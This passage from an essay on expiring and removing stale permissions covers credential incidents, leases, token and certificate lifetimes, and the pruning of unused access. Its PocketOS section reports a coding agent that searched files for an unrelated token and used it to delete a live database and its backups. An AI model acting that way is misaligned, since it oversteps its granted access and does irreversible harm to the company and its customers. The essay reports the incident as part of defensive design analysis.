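With replacement every 30 days, the chance rises to 1 − (2/30)² ≈ 99.6%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of regular replacement, since a thief who expects credentials to stop working soon will use them sooner.

Leaving the four credentials in place also went against the principle of fail-safe defaults. If the staff had switched them off, a service would probably have broken and revealed the mistake before the intruder did.

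At both Microsoft and Cloudflare, the intruders used old access to create new access. At Cloudflare, the intruder created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a way back in if the company removed the service account. An expiry date therefore has to take effect before an intruder gets in. If the old permission expires a day later, the intruder can keep using the new one.

### The automated system does something nobody intended

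Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of program code it had stopped using nine years earlier. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's automated router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. A function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

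In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but those servers then started Power Peg too. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent employees 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Knight later agreed to pay another $12 million to settle the charges, according to an enforcement database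 at NYU Law (2013).

The problem was code that had outlived its purpose, although people sometimes tell this as a story about forgotten access. The router's permission to trade was still in active use. The router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and Knight would have renewed its permission without hesitation. If Knight had set a date for deleting Power Peg when it stopped using the function in 2003, the eighth server would have had no old function to start. The SEC also thought that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. A limit on amounts might also have reduced the loss. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

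#### The PocketOS deletion

In the second case, an AI agent used a real permission, though it isn't clear that the permission was old. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

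The agent was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system when a credential did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume. According to accounts in the AI Incident Database (2026), it searched the company's code for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to a post on the blog feed Bubbles, the token was meant for adding and removing web addresses but could also delete live data. The company had not realised this, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

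The deletion disrupted PocketOS and its customers for about 30 hours, and the company eventually got the data back. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises some caution about the details, because part of the account comes from the chatbot's explanation of what it did, and such explanations are often unreliable.

It is unclear from the reports whether PocketOS still needed the token, so an expiry date may or may not have prevented the deletion. If somebody had made the token months earlier for one change of address, an expiry date a day later would have made it useless to the agent. If the company changed addresses every week, it would have kept renewing the token, which would still have worked. A token that could only change addresses would have prevented the deletion in either case.

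PocketOS had not given the agent this token for its task. An agent that can read a company's files may be able to use any working credential it finds there, including those made for other programs. Each leftover credential therefore adds to what the agent can do, even if the agent's own permissions are narrow and recent. A company that runs such agents has a good reason to put end dates on its older scripts and tools too.

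### An old permission comes to allow more

For over a decade Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets. A developer who wanted a map on a website put the key in the page, where any visitor could read it. The key only identified the project that Google should bill.

In late February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that many of these keys had since become sensitive. Leon works for Truffle Security, which looks for leaked credentials. Its researchers scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 public keys, including some of Google's own, that also worked for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. A stranger with such a key could read files that the project's owners had uploaded to Gemini, or use Gemini at the owners' expense.

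Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the report, thought the order of events made this more than a mistake by developers. The developer first publishes a harmless key. Later, somebody switches on Gemini for the same project, perhaps a colleague who has never seen the website. The published key then also works for Gemini. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* (2026) gives the exact count as 2,863 keys and says that Google gave no explicit warning when keys gained this access. According to PPC Land, Google first dismissed Truffle Security's report but later accepted it and began to fix the problem.

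Leon showed what a stranger could do with the 2,863 exposed keys, but the number of owners who lost files or received a large bill may be much smaller.

A yearly expiry date would have removed some of these keys, such as those on abandoned websites. But most owners of a working map would have renewed its key, because they would have been deciding whether the site still needed a map. Replacing the key would probably not have helped, since a new one for the same project would also have worked for Gemini. Google could have prevented the problem by limiting existing keys to the services that were available when the developer created them, and requiring a new decision before any of them worked for Gemini.

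### One test for all the cases

The table applies three forms of expiry to each case: the permission expires after one year unless somebody renews it, after 60 days without use, or when the work ends or changes.

| Case | One year | 60 days without use | Work ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, companies still using it | No, they would have renewed | No | No |
| Drift, Zscaler | Only if the year had ended by early August | No, it had stopped using Drift less than 60 days before | Yes |
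| Microsoft | Probably, unless renewed by reflex | Only if the application was idle | Probably |
| Cloudflare | Probably not | Probably not, since the belief that they were unused was wrong | No |
| Knight Capital | No | No, the router traded every day | No, though it would have worked for the code |
| PocketOS | Only if the year had ended by 24 April | Only if nobody had used the token recently | Yes, if the token was for a single change |
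| Google keys | Only where nobody renewed | No, while visitors still loaded the map | Yes, if switching on Gemini had counted as a change |

A one-year limit would probably have prevented only the intrusion at Microsoft. Ending permissions when the work ends or changes is more effective, but only if the company does so promptly. Zscaler knew it had stopped using Drift but still waited to end its permission.

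### Stale permissions that do no harm

People write incident reports when something goes wrong, not when an old permission stays in place for another year without consequences. Cases like these therefore can't show how dangerous a stale permission usually is.

Suppose that companies around the world have a million stale permissions and that ten of them lead to serious harm in a year. The yearly risk for each one is then 1 in 100,000. If there are 100 million stale permissions instead, the risk is 1 in 10 million, even though the same ten incidents appear in the news. If serious harm costs $5 million on average, a stale permission has an expected cost of $50 a year in the first case and 50 cents in the second. Checking a permission that is known to be stale might take ten minutes of an administrator's time, at a cost of $10, so it would be worthwhile only in the first case.

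The counts of dormant agents give some idea of how common forgotten permissions are, but they don't include what later happened to those permissions. Published cases also leave out some of the harm, because a thief who copies data with an old key may escape notice, and a small company that does notice may tell only its customers.

To get a better estimate, researchers would have to follow a random sample of stale permissions and a sample of permissions still in use for several years. The Drift theft almost provided such a comparison, because the thief took tokens from both current and former customers, but most of the companies' statements don't mention whether they were still using Drift. Even a good average would hide large differences between permissions, because a leftover right to delete a database can do more damage than a leftover right to read one calendar.

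## Ending a permission at a fixed time

Computer scientists studied end dates long before companies had AI agents. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) used them to solve a problem with copies of files. They defined a *lease* as giving its holder certain rights over something "for a limited period of time".

In the network they describe, many computers use files stored on one server. Each computer keeps copies of the files it reads often, because reading a copy is faster than fetching the original. To keep the copies from going out of date, the server delays any change to a file until every computer with a copy has agreed. But a crashed computer can't agree, so it could block a change for as long as it stayed broken.

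A lease puts a limit on the wait. Gray and Cheriton's example is a workstation that runs the typesetting program LaTeX:

1. Issue: the workstation fetches the program from the server and gets a lease on it for, say, ten seconds. During that time nobody can change the program without the workstation's agreement.
2. Use: five seconds later the workstation runs its copy again without contacting the server.
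3. Renewal: after the ten seconds are up, the workstation has to check with the server before it uses the copy again. The server extends the lease and sends the new version if there is one.
4. Lapse: an administrator installs a new version. If a workstation with a lease doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change.

A crashed workstation can hold up the others for ten seconds at most, and nobody has to find out what happened to it.

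At the wholesaler, though, the manager has gone and the agent is still running, so it can keep asking for extensions. Gray and Cheriton mention a mild version of this problem, in which a computer that renews its leases early to save time keeps renewing them when nobody is using the files. A lease ends the rights of a holder that has disappeared, but it ends a forgotten permission only if renewal requires more than a request from the agent.

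Gray and Cheriton also worked out how long a lease should last. If a computer reads a file R times a second, a lease of t seconds covers the read that started it and about Rt later reads. The computer therefore sends 1/(1 + Rt) as many requests as it would if it checked with the server at every read. They measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cuts the requests to about 10% and a thirty-second lease to about 4%. With ten-second leases, the server's total traffic is only 4.5% higher than with leases that never end.

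Permanent rights would therefore have saved them very little. But their renewals took a few thousandths of a second of machine time, and the result could be different if each took ten minutes of a manager's time.

### Short-lived tokens and long-lived permissions

The invoice agent's access tokens look like leases, since each one lasts an hour and the agent has to exchange its refresh token for the next. This limits how long a stolen access token is useful. Someone who copies one at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average. The agent sends the access token with every request and the refresh token only when it needs a new access token, so it makes sense for the more exposed token to expire sooner. The protection disappears if the thief gets both tokens, as in the Drift case.

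Short-lived tokens also help when somebody withdraws a permission. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it. If the manager withdraws consent at 10:05, a mail service that relies on the token alone may keep accepting a token issued at 10:00 until it expires at 11:00. With a token that lasted a month, the delay could be weeks.

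But silent refreshing leaves the consent in place, so the agent can still get new access tokens in September. Short-lived credentials therefore don't make the grant short-lived. One way to check how long the grant lasts is to work out when access would end if everyone at the company stopped paying attention today but all the software kept running.

| Arrangement for the invoice agent | Life of the credential | When access ends if nobody acts |
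|---|---|---|
| IT's software replaces the key every month | One month | Never |
| Hourly access tokens, refresh token with no end date | One hour | Never |
| Hourly access tokens, refresh token that gets another 90 days at each use | One hour | Never, while the agent keeps running |
| Hourly access tokens, consent that ends on 31 May | One hour | 31 May |
| Key that lasts a year, write access that ends on 31 May | One year | 31 May |

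In the last row, the credential remains valid after the grant ends. From 1 June the key still identifies the agent, but the accounting system no longer finds any write access for that agent. Companies with strict rules about replacing keys might consider this arrangement the worst of the five, although it is one of only two that end the access. It gives a thief longer to use a stolen key during the project, so a company would ideally limit how long both the key and the grant last.

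### Permissions passed to other agents

An agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, which then needs some of the first agent's permissions. If the second agent's permissions could outlast the first's, an agent whose permissions were about to expire could keep its access by delegating to another agent.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, rules this out with a limit on each step of the chain:

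τ(i+1) ≤ τ(i)

Here τ(i) is the time limit on an agent's permission at step i, and τ(i+1) is the limit after the agent passes that permission to a second agent. The second agent can get the same time or less, and only permissions that the first agent had.

The rule isn't quite enough by itself, because τ is a length of time and not a date. Suppose the invoice agent gets one hour of write access at 9:00 and passes one hour of it to a second agent at 9:45. The two limits are equal, as the rule allows, but the second agent's hour would run until 10:45. Tallam's design prevents this by allowing a request only if the permission is unexpired at every step of the chain, so both agents lose access at 10:00.

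That works if the accounting system has access to the whole chain. If it receives only the second agent's token, that token has to include the end time. A company can then apply the same rule to end times, e(i+1) ≤ e(i), where e(i) is when the permission at step i expires. At 9:45 the invoice agent has fifteen minutes left, so it can pass on a permission for at most fifteen minutes.

Ibrahim and Li also attach conditions to each delegation, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or a requirement to run on secure hardware, and their system checks these conditions when the agent makes a request. A ten-second permission might suit a helper that looks up a single invoice.

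Tallam's design requires every delegation to have an end date. For work that lasts months, a controller renews the permission at intervals, and each renewal is recorded so that an auditor can see how often it was renewed. But if the controller is a program that approves every renewal, the arrangement works like a refresh token with better records. The design is also largely untried, because Tallam tested the decision-making software but not a complete system with live agents.

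### Limits on renewal

A renewal should only keep or reduce an agent's permissions, and any new permission should need its own application. If a project manager could request another month and access to payroll on the same form, a busy approver might approve both as routine. If the grant contains a wildcard, the renewal should list the actions the wildcard covered when the permission was first granted, so that it doesn't also approve actions added since.

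A limit on the number of renewals also helps. In the earlier model, a company that makes four grants a month for six months each, and renews 90% of those that expire, ends up holding 240. If it allows at most two renewals, the average life of a grant in months is

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 16.3,

and the company ends up with about 65. Anyone who still needs the permission after eighteen months has to apply again and give a reason. The limit achieves little if approvers wave the new applications through, and whether people make real decisions at such moments is a separate problem.

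An agent must not be able to extend its own permission. The expiry date should be set in the system that checks the agent's requests, where only someone other than the agent can change it. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stop work on 31 May is not enough, because the agent could misread it, or an outsider could send a message persuading the agent to ignore it. The checking system should also use its own clock. Gray and Cheriton warn that a computer with a slow clock may continue to use a lease after it has expired by the server's clock.

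An agent with permission to create accounts could unintentionally get around its end date by creating an account that doesn't expire. The company can prevent this by applying the rule for delegation chains to everything the agent creates.

### Choosing a lifetime

The wholesaler could pick 31 May because it knew when the project was due to finish. When nobody knows how long a permission will be needed, an organisation can use a simple model to estimate how often to check whether it is still needed.

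Suppose the need lasts D days and the permission lasts L days at a time. Each renewal imposes a burden c, mostly the time of the person who decides. Each day that the permission outlasts the need adds an expected harm h.

Over D days there are about D/L renewals, which cost cD/L. If the need is equally likely to end at any point between two renewals, the permission stays stale for L/2 days on average, which costs hL/2. The total is

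cD/L + hL/2.

A longer lifetime lowers the cost of renewals but raises the cost of stale days. The total is lowest where its slope, −cD/L² + h/2, is zero. The best lifetime is therefore

L\* = √(2cD/h).

If a permission is needed for 360 days, each renewal costs $5 and each stale day costs 10 cents in harm, L\* is about 190 days. The company spends about $9.50 on renewals and loses the same amount to stale days, for a total of $19. The lifetime doesn't need to be exact, because halving or doubling it would raise the total by only a quarter.

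The harm per day is much harder to estimate than the cost of a renewal. The last section's two guesses for an average stale permission, $50 and 50 cents a year, give lifetimes of about 160 and 1,600 days. A 1,600-day lifetime is more than four times as long as the need for the permission, so the permission would never be renewed and the model no longer makes sense. For a permission to delete a live database, a company might estimate the harm at $10 a day, which gives a lifetime of 19 days.

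The model also assumes that the person deciding on a renewal will notice when the need has ended and refuse. It treats each day that a permission outlasts the need for it as equally harmful, and it leaves out early revocation and the damage from cutting off work that people still need.

The assumption that the renewer notices when a permission is no longer needed matters most when software handles the renewals. If automation cuts the cost of a renewal to 5 cents, the formula gives a lifetime of 19 days and a total cost of $1.90. But a program that renews every permission will also renew the ones nobody needs, so the stale period lasts until somebody steps in, instead of half of 19 days. At 10 cents a day, a year of unnoticed access costs $36.50, about twice the $17 that the cheaper renewals saved.

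Automatic renewal makes short lifetimes practical because nobody has to decide whether to approve each renewal. This works for credentials, which are given short lifetimes so that stolen copies soon become useless. It works for permissions only if the software checks for evidence that the permission is still needed, such as whether the project is still open.

### Web certificates

The largest move to shorter lifetimes is happening on the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a credential called a *TLS certificate*, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that web address. A *certificate authority* issues it after checking that the applicant controls the address. Until the certificate expires, anyone with the matching private key can impersonate the site.

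*Ballot SC081v3* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, will cut the maximum life of TLS certificates from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five authorities voted for the change, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* confirms that the first step took effect on 15 March 2026. The limit is now 200 days, and according to DigiCert, a certificate authority, it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029. The forum spread out the steps partly so that it could change course if problems appeared.

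The forum argues that a certificate describes the situation on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as time passes. It also argues that revocation works badly at this scale. To check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, a browser may have to contact another server, which slows down the page and sometimes fails. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, report that Chrome and Edge didn't check revocation for ordinary certificates. Browsers that did check often carried on if they got no answer, so an attacker who could intercept the traffic could block the check. An end date is in the certificate itself, so the browser needs only a clock to apply it.

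Ma and colleagues looked for certificates that could let the wrong party impersonate a site, for example because the owner had sold the address or moved to another hosting company. In three months of 2022 they found about 695,000 domains that had left Cloudflare while Cloudflare might still have had a working key for them. Like the former Drift customers, these owners had stopped using a service without ending its access.

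The researchers then recalculated the end dates as if shorter limits had applied. A 90-day limit would have removed 75% to 87% of the days on which such certificates were stale but still valid, depending on the cause, and a 45-day limit 90% to 98%. (The paper's introduction gives a lower range of 29% to 67% for the 90-day limit.) These estimates are probably too optimistic, because they leave out stale certificates that software would have renewed. The researchers note that automatic issuing can prolong the problem, since someone who plans to sell a domain will probably stop ordering certificates by hand but may forget to switch off a program that orders them. An earlier cut also had mixed results, as the number of these stale certificates continued to grow after browsers lowered the limit to 398 days in 2020.

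A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* objected that such risks are "accepted risks by design", because a site owner who hires a hosting company chooses to trust it. This argument is reasonable while the contract lasts but less convincing afterwards, and it doesn't apply to someone who buys a domain from a stranger who still has a valid key.

#### A standing permission behind short certificates

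The certificate authority Let's Encrypt chose its certificate lifetimes partly to encourage people to automate replacement, which few people will want to do by hand every six weeks. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that it settled on 90 days in 2015 because that was short enough to favour automation but long enough for people to manage without it. Most of its certificates still last 90 days, although customers can choose six-day ones. The standard lifetime will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, according to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

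Automatic renewal on the web still requires the authority to confirm that the applicant controls the address. Authorities may reuse an earlier confirmation for a limited period, which the forum is cutting from 398 days to 10. Let's Encrypt will reduce its own period from 30 days to seven hours.

In one common method, the applicant's software proves control of a domain by publishing a new record in the domain name system, the internet's address book, for each certificate. The software therefore needs a powerful credential that lets it change those records, and companies often end up with copies of it in many places. Let's Encrypt's *DNS-PERSIST-01* (2026) describes an alternative in which the owner publishes a single record naming the authority and the account that may obtain certificates, and every later renewal uses that same record.

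This is useful, but the permission lasts as long as the record does. Suppose the wholesaler publishes a record naming its hosting company's account, then moves to another host and forgets to delete the record. The old host could keep obtaining new certificates for the wholesaler's address, even though each one is valid for only 45 days.

The draft standard *ACME dns-persist-01* (2025) lets the owner add a date called "persistUntil", after which authorities must not accept the record. But the date is optional, and an owner who wants to avoid maintenance has a reason to leave it out.

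### When needed access expires

An end date can also stop work that people still depend on. On 6 December 2018, millions of O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day. Ericsson, which supplied software for the network, traced the fault to an expired certificate. On 3 February 2020, Microsoft Teams failed for several hours after Microsoft let an authentication certificate expire. Both certificates were still needed, so their expiry did harm without removing any outdated access.

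Shorter lifetimes create more chances for such mistakes. Akamai, which sells internet security services, estimates that moving from yearly to 47-day certificates will multiply the work of managing them by nine, and says that tracking them in spreadsheets will inevitably cause outages. Akamai has a commercial interest in saying this, but its estimate of the extra work is about right for a company that replaces each certificate by hand.

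Frequent renewal also gives people practice. A yearly renewal can fail because the person who did it last time has left. When a program renews every month, people notice its faults soon after someone introduces them. The CA/Browser Forum expects more dependable automation as a side benefit of its schedule. It also points out that certificate authorities must already revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, so site owners should be able to replace one at a day's notice.

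The lifetime formula can include the cost of outages caused by failed renewals. If one renewal in a hundred goes wrong and causes $500 of damage, the expected cost of each renewal rises by $5. In the earlier example, this doubles the cost to $10 and lengthens the best lifetime from 190 days to about 270. Better renewal procedures would shorten the best lifetime again.

#### Warnings and overlap

Let's Encrypt recommends renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its life. That leaves 30 days to fix a failed renewal for a 90-day certificate, 15 days for a 45-day certificate, and two days for a six-day certificate. Software that renews on a fixed schedule may need changing, because a program that renews every 60 days would leave a site that uses 45-day certificates without a valid one for 15 days at a time. Let's Encrypt also offers a service that provides renewal times to the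 software, and advises site owners to set up alerts for renewals that don't happen on time.

When a person has to decide whether to renew a permission, the expiry warning must reach someone who can make that decision. A warning sent to the wholesaler's former project manager, who has moved to another department, might go unread. The warning should go to whoever now runs the department, with a copy to IT, early enough to allow for a fortnight's holiday.

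Spreading out expiry dates limits the damage from a single mistake. If 240 yearly permissions all expire on 31 December, somebody has to make 240 decisions over the holidays, and one fault in the renewal software could stop every program at once. If the dates were spread evenly over the year, about 20 permissions would expire each month.

IT can also issue the new key a week before the old one expires and let both work in the meantime, so the agent can switch back if the new one fails. A thief could steal either key during that week, but avoiding an outage is usually worth the small added risk.

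#### Stopping in the middle of a task

Even with good warnings, some permissions will expire while an agent is working. If the invoice agent loses its access after it has recorded a payment but before it has marked the invoice as paid, the books will be wrong. The agent should therefore check how much time it has left before each step, and start only what it can finish. Gray and Cheriton similarly leave a margin by having the computer treat its lease as over slightly before the server does, to allow for slow messages and differences between clocks.

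Tallam's design records the state of the work before each action that has outside effects and pairs the action with another that reverses it, such as removing a payment entry the agent has just made. The approach comes from databases, where programmers break long jobs into small steps they can undo one by one. Tallam acknowledges that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, and requires explicit permission for them.

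The order in which permissions end also matters. The invoice agent should first lose permission to send reminders, then write access, and finally mailbox access, so that it doesn't send reminders to customers who have paid. It can use its final minutes to list the payments it hasn't matched, so that a person can take over.

### Permissions that may not need an end date

An expiry date may be more trouble than it is worth for some permissions. Suppose a small agent reads the wholesaler's public price list every morning and posts a copy on an internal page. If it continues for years after people stop reading the page, the worst likely result is some wasted computing time. If the harm is a tenth of a cent a day, the lifetime formula gives about 1,900 days, so a yearly renewal would mostly waste people's time and could make them less careful with the renewals that matter.

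The case for a standing permission is strongest when mistakes do little harm and people can easily undo them. Sorting messages into folders would qualify, as long as the agent can't delete them. Sending reminders to customers fails this test because even a minor message can't be taken back. Reading confidential mail would fail too, because although reading changes nothing, nobody can make a leaked message secret again.

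A company also has to be sure that a permission without an end date will stay minor. Google's map keys did not stay minor. Such a permission should therefore cover a fixed list of actions.

Gray and Cheriton's method for handling rarely changed files would suit many minor permissions. The server regularly renews the leases on all these files together, without waiting for requests. To change one file, it leaves that file out of the next renewal and waits for its lease to run out. A company could likewise renew all its minor permissions in one batch every quarter, and let any of them expire by taking it off the list. Nobody would have to decide on each one separately, and if the company abandoned the list, all the permissions would lapse within three months.

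## Ending a permission that is not being used

When nobody knows how long a program will need a permission, a company can track whether the program uses it and end the permission once it has gone unused for long enough. Nobody has to guess an expiry date, and a permission in daily use doesn't lapse in the middle of the work.

Glozshtein (2024), in *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities*, reports that companies often don't know which of their programs' accounts are unused. Glozshtein works for Oasis Security, which sells software for this job, but the claim is plausible. A record of use fills that gap, and switching a permission off before deleting it reduces the fear of breaking something. The full procedure has seven steps:

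1. Record: the system that checks requests notes the date whenever a program uses a permission.
2. Compare: software compares the list of permissions with the uses recorded in a recent period, the *observation window*.
3. Flag: it marks every permission that has no recorded use in the window.
4. Notify: it tells the owner which permission will stop working, and when.
5. Disable: if the owner doesn't object, it switches the permission off but keeps the settings.
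6. Wait: the IT department watches for complaints and failed requests.
7. Delete: if there are none, the software removes the permission for good.

A record of when each credential was last used can prevent mistakes by itself. Cloudflare's staff left four stolen credentials unchanged because they mistakenly believed nobody used them, and such a record could have corrected that belief.

### How current systems do it

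The table compares two cloud services with two consumer products. Its sources are *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), *Overview of role recommendations* from Google Cloud, *App hibernation* from Android Developers, and source code for the Chrome browser from Chromium (2025).

| System | Window | What counts as use | What is exempt | What happens |
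|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90 days by default, adjustable from 1 to 365 | A request to a service, even if AWS refuses it | Accounts, users and roles that the company excludes; roles that belong to AWS's own services | AWS notifies the company |
| Google Cloud | At most 90 days; a project can get advice after 30 or 60 | A request that needs the permission, or a test of whether the account has it | Roles with a condition attached; a project's only owner | Google recommends a change |
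| Android | "A few months" | Opening the app, using its widget or a notification, or a call from another app | Work apps, apps without an icon in the launcher, device-management apps, some phone companies' apps, app stores, apps the user exempts | Android removes the permissions |
| Chrome | 60 days | A visit to the site | Notifications, which have their own rule; sites whose permissions the user has restored | Chrome removes the permissions |

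Neither cloud service removes anything by itself. AWS reports unused roles, keys, passwords and individual permissions, and has added links for deleting them and suggestions for narrower policies (AWS, 2024). Its Security Hub, a dashboard for security problems, uses a fixed 90-day window to judge whether something is unused. According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, the software rechecks each report every 24 hours and closes it if the permission is in use again.

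Google Cloud suggests removing a role or replacing it with a smaller one, and an administrator accepts or dismisses the suggestion. Google Cloud explains that 90 days of records can miss some of the permissions a person needs, for instance if their work was interrupted. A machine-learning model is used to identify permissions that an account hasn't used lately but will need again. If many people who use permissions A and B also use C, the model tends to keep C for someone who has used only A and B.

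Android and Chrome remove unused permissions without waiting for anyone to decide. Mistakes there probably do less harm, because the person who needs the permission is usually using the phone or browser and can grant it again. When a program runs at night, nobody is there to do that.

On recent versions of Android, an unused app also loses its background work and notifications. According to the Android Open Source Project, the user gets a message listing the affected apps. If the user opens one again, it can resume its background work, but the user has to grant its permissions again. A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the limit of "a few months" was deliberately vague, to stop developers from gaming it. However, *Android 12*, on the personal blog billauer.co.il, shows the setting on one phone as 7,776,000,000 milliseconds (90 days).

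Chrome tracks visits to a site rather than use of each permission, so a news site that was given camera access for one interview keeps it if the user still reads the site every morning. Notifications need a different rule because a site can send them to people who no longer visit it. Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that Chrome withdraws notification permission only if the user rarely responds and the site sends a lot of notifications. Users interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications, and in Google's tests the removals barely changed total clicks.

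Mozilla's *Unused Permission Expiry* describes a feature in Firefox's test builds with a much longer time limit, which removes a site's permissions after 13 months without a click or keystroke there.

### Automatic removal at Netflix

Netflix built a program called Repokid that removes unused cloud permissions without waiting for an administrator. Travis McPeak, one of its developers, told the computing association USENIX (2018) that reviews by hand didn't work because the security team had too few people to keep checking and didn't know when an application had changed and no longer needed a permission.

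Each new application at Netflix starts with a basic set of permissions. Repokid observes what the application does, removes the permissions it doesn't use and restores them if it detects a failure, according to tl;dr sec's *Netflix’s Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*, a summary of a talk by McPeak and a colleague. An abandoned application eventually has no permissions left.

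Repokid's default settings, listed in Netflix's *AWS Least Privilege for Distributed, High-Velocity Deployment*, exempt any role less than 90 days old, since a new program may not have had a chance to use its permissions. AWS similarly checks only permissions that have existed for the whole window. Neither would therefore flag a brand-new chatbot, whereas Token Security's count of never-used chatbots might have included one.

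An administrator can have Repokid remove permissions immediately or schedule the removal, by default for seven days later. Repokid stores the earlier versions of each policy that it has seen, so an administrator can restore one with a single command. Companies can list programs that do necessary but occasional work, and Repokid will skip them.

However, Repokid can't remove permissions for single unused actions. Policy Sentry's *Comparison to other tools* points out that the AWS data Repokid relies on covers only whole services. A program that only reads files would therefore keep its permission to delete them, because both actions belong to the storage service. AWS now records many individual actions too, but only administrative ones, such as creating or changing a resource, so an administrator still can't tell from these records whether a program has ever deleted a file.

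Some tools instead build a new policy from the log of what a program did. AWS offers one, but Security Boulevard's *least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) warns that many actions don't appear in the log, so the new policy may leave out vital permissions. Software should treat a missing record as unknown, not as proof of disuse. Firefox, for example, never expires a permission if it has no data on the user's activity at that site.

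### How often a needed permission looks unused

Even a complete record can mislead if the window is too short. Suppose a program uses a permission at random times, with an average gap of m days between uses. The chance that a window of W days contains no use at all is

e^(−W/m),

where e is about 2.718. With a 90-day window, a permission that a program uses about once a month has a chance of e^(−3), or 5%, of looking unused. For one that it uses about once a quarter, the chance is e^(−1), or 37%.

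| Average gap between uses | 60-day window | 90-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.02% | Under 0.001% | Almost zero |
| 30 days | 14% | 5% | Under 0.001% |
| 90 days | 51% | 37% | 2% |
| 365 days | 85% | 78% | 37% |

These are the chances of a mistake at a single check. If software checks every day, a needed permission has many more opportunities to look unused. Starting from one use, the average time until the first gap of W days is

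m(e^(W/m) − 1).

Suppose a company deletes any permission the first time it goes 90 days without use. If programs run at random times, the company would cut off one that runs about once a quarter after an average of about 155 days (five months), and one that runs about once a month after about 573 days (19 months).

Real work often follows a regular schedule. A 90-day rule will never flag a permission used on the first of every month, but it will flag one used once a year, about nine months before the next run. AWS's longest window, 365 days, is too short if a yearly job starts even a day late, while Firefox's 13 months would allow a delay of about a month. An AWS administrator who suspects a yearly job can look further back before deciding, because AWS generally tracks the use of services for at least 400 days.

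The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many permissions are stale. Suppose a company has 100 stale permissions, which nobody needs or uses, and 100 that programs use about once a quarter. A 90-day check flags all the stale ones and about 37 of the others, so 27% of the flags are wrong. A 365-day window would flag only about two of the needed permissions, but it would leave every stale one in place for nine more months.

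### Disabling before deleting

A company can avoid much of this trade-off by disabling a permission first and deleting it later. Suppose it disables a permission after W days without use, then deletes it after another V days unless a program has tried to use it. A thief can do nothing with the permission once it is off. But the company deletes a needed permission only if no program asks for it in W + V days, and the chance of that is

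e^(−(W+V)/m).

If the company disables a permission after 90 days without use and waits another 90 days before deleting it, the chance of deleting one that is used quarterly falls from 37% to 14%. If it waits 275 days after disabling the permission, the chance is 2%. That is the same as with a 365-day window, but the permission is off for the last 275 days.

A program that still needs the permission will fail once while it is disabled, so the permission should be quick to restore. Switching the saved settings back on might take ten minutes, while working out the permissions of an old program whose author has left could take days. The error message should name the disabled permission and go to someone who can restore it. This is especially important for work with a deadline, such as closing the annual accounts.

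Chrome lists the permissions it has removed for about a month so that the user can easily restore them. But once a user restores a site's permissions, Chrome exempts the site from later removals. Someone who restores camera access for one last call may leave it in place for years. A company would do better to restart the expiry period after each restoration, and perhaps lengthen it.

Owners can prevent many mistakes by declaring how often a program runs. AWS's exclusions and Repokid's list could both protect a program that runs yearly, but people can forget an exclusion that has no end date. Basing the window on the schedule is safer. A program that runs every January could have a window of 13 months, so if it misses a January, the software will flag it in February.

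### What a record of use can miss

A program may use a permission every day for a purpose that ended long ago. For example, a company might switch to a new delivery firm but leave a program running that sends the old firm a list of customers' addresses each night. The record would show regular use, so the permission would look necessary. Similarly, when programs share an account, one program's use of a permission can make it look as if the others need it too.

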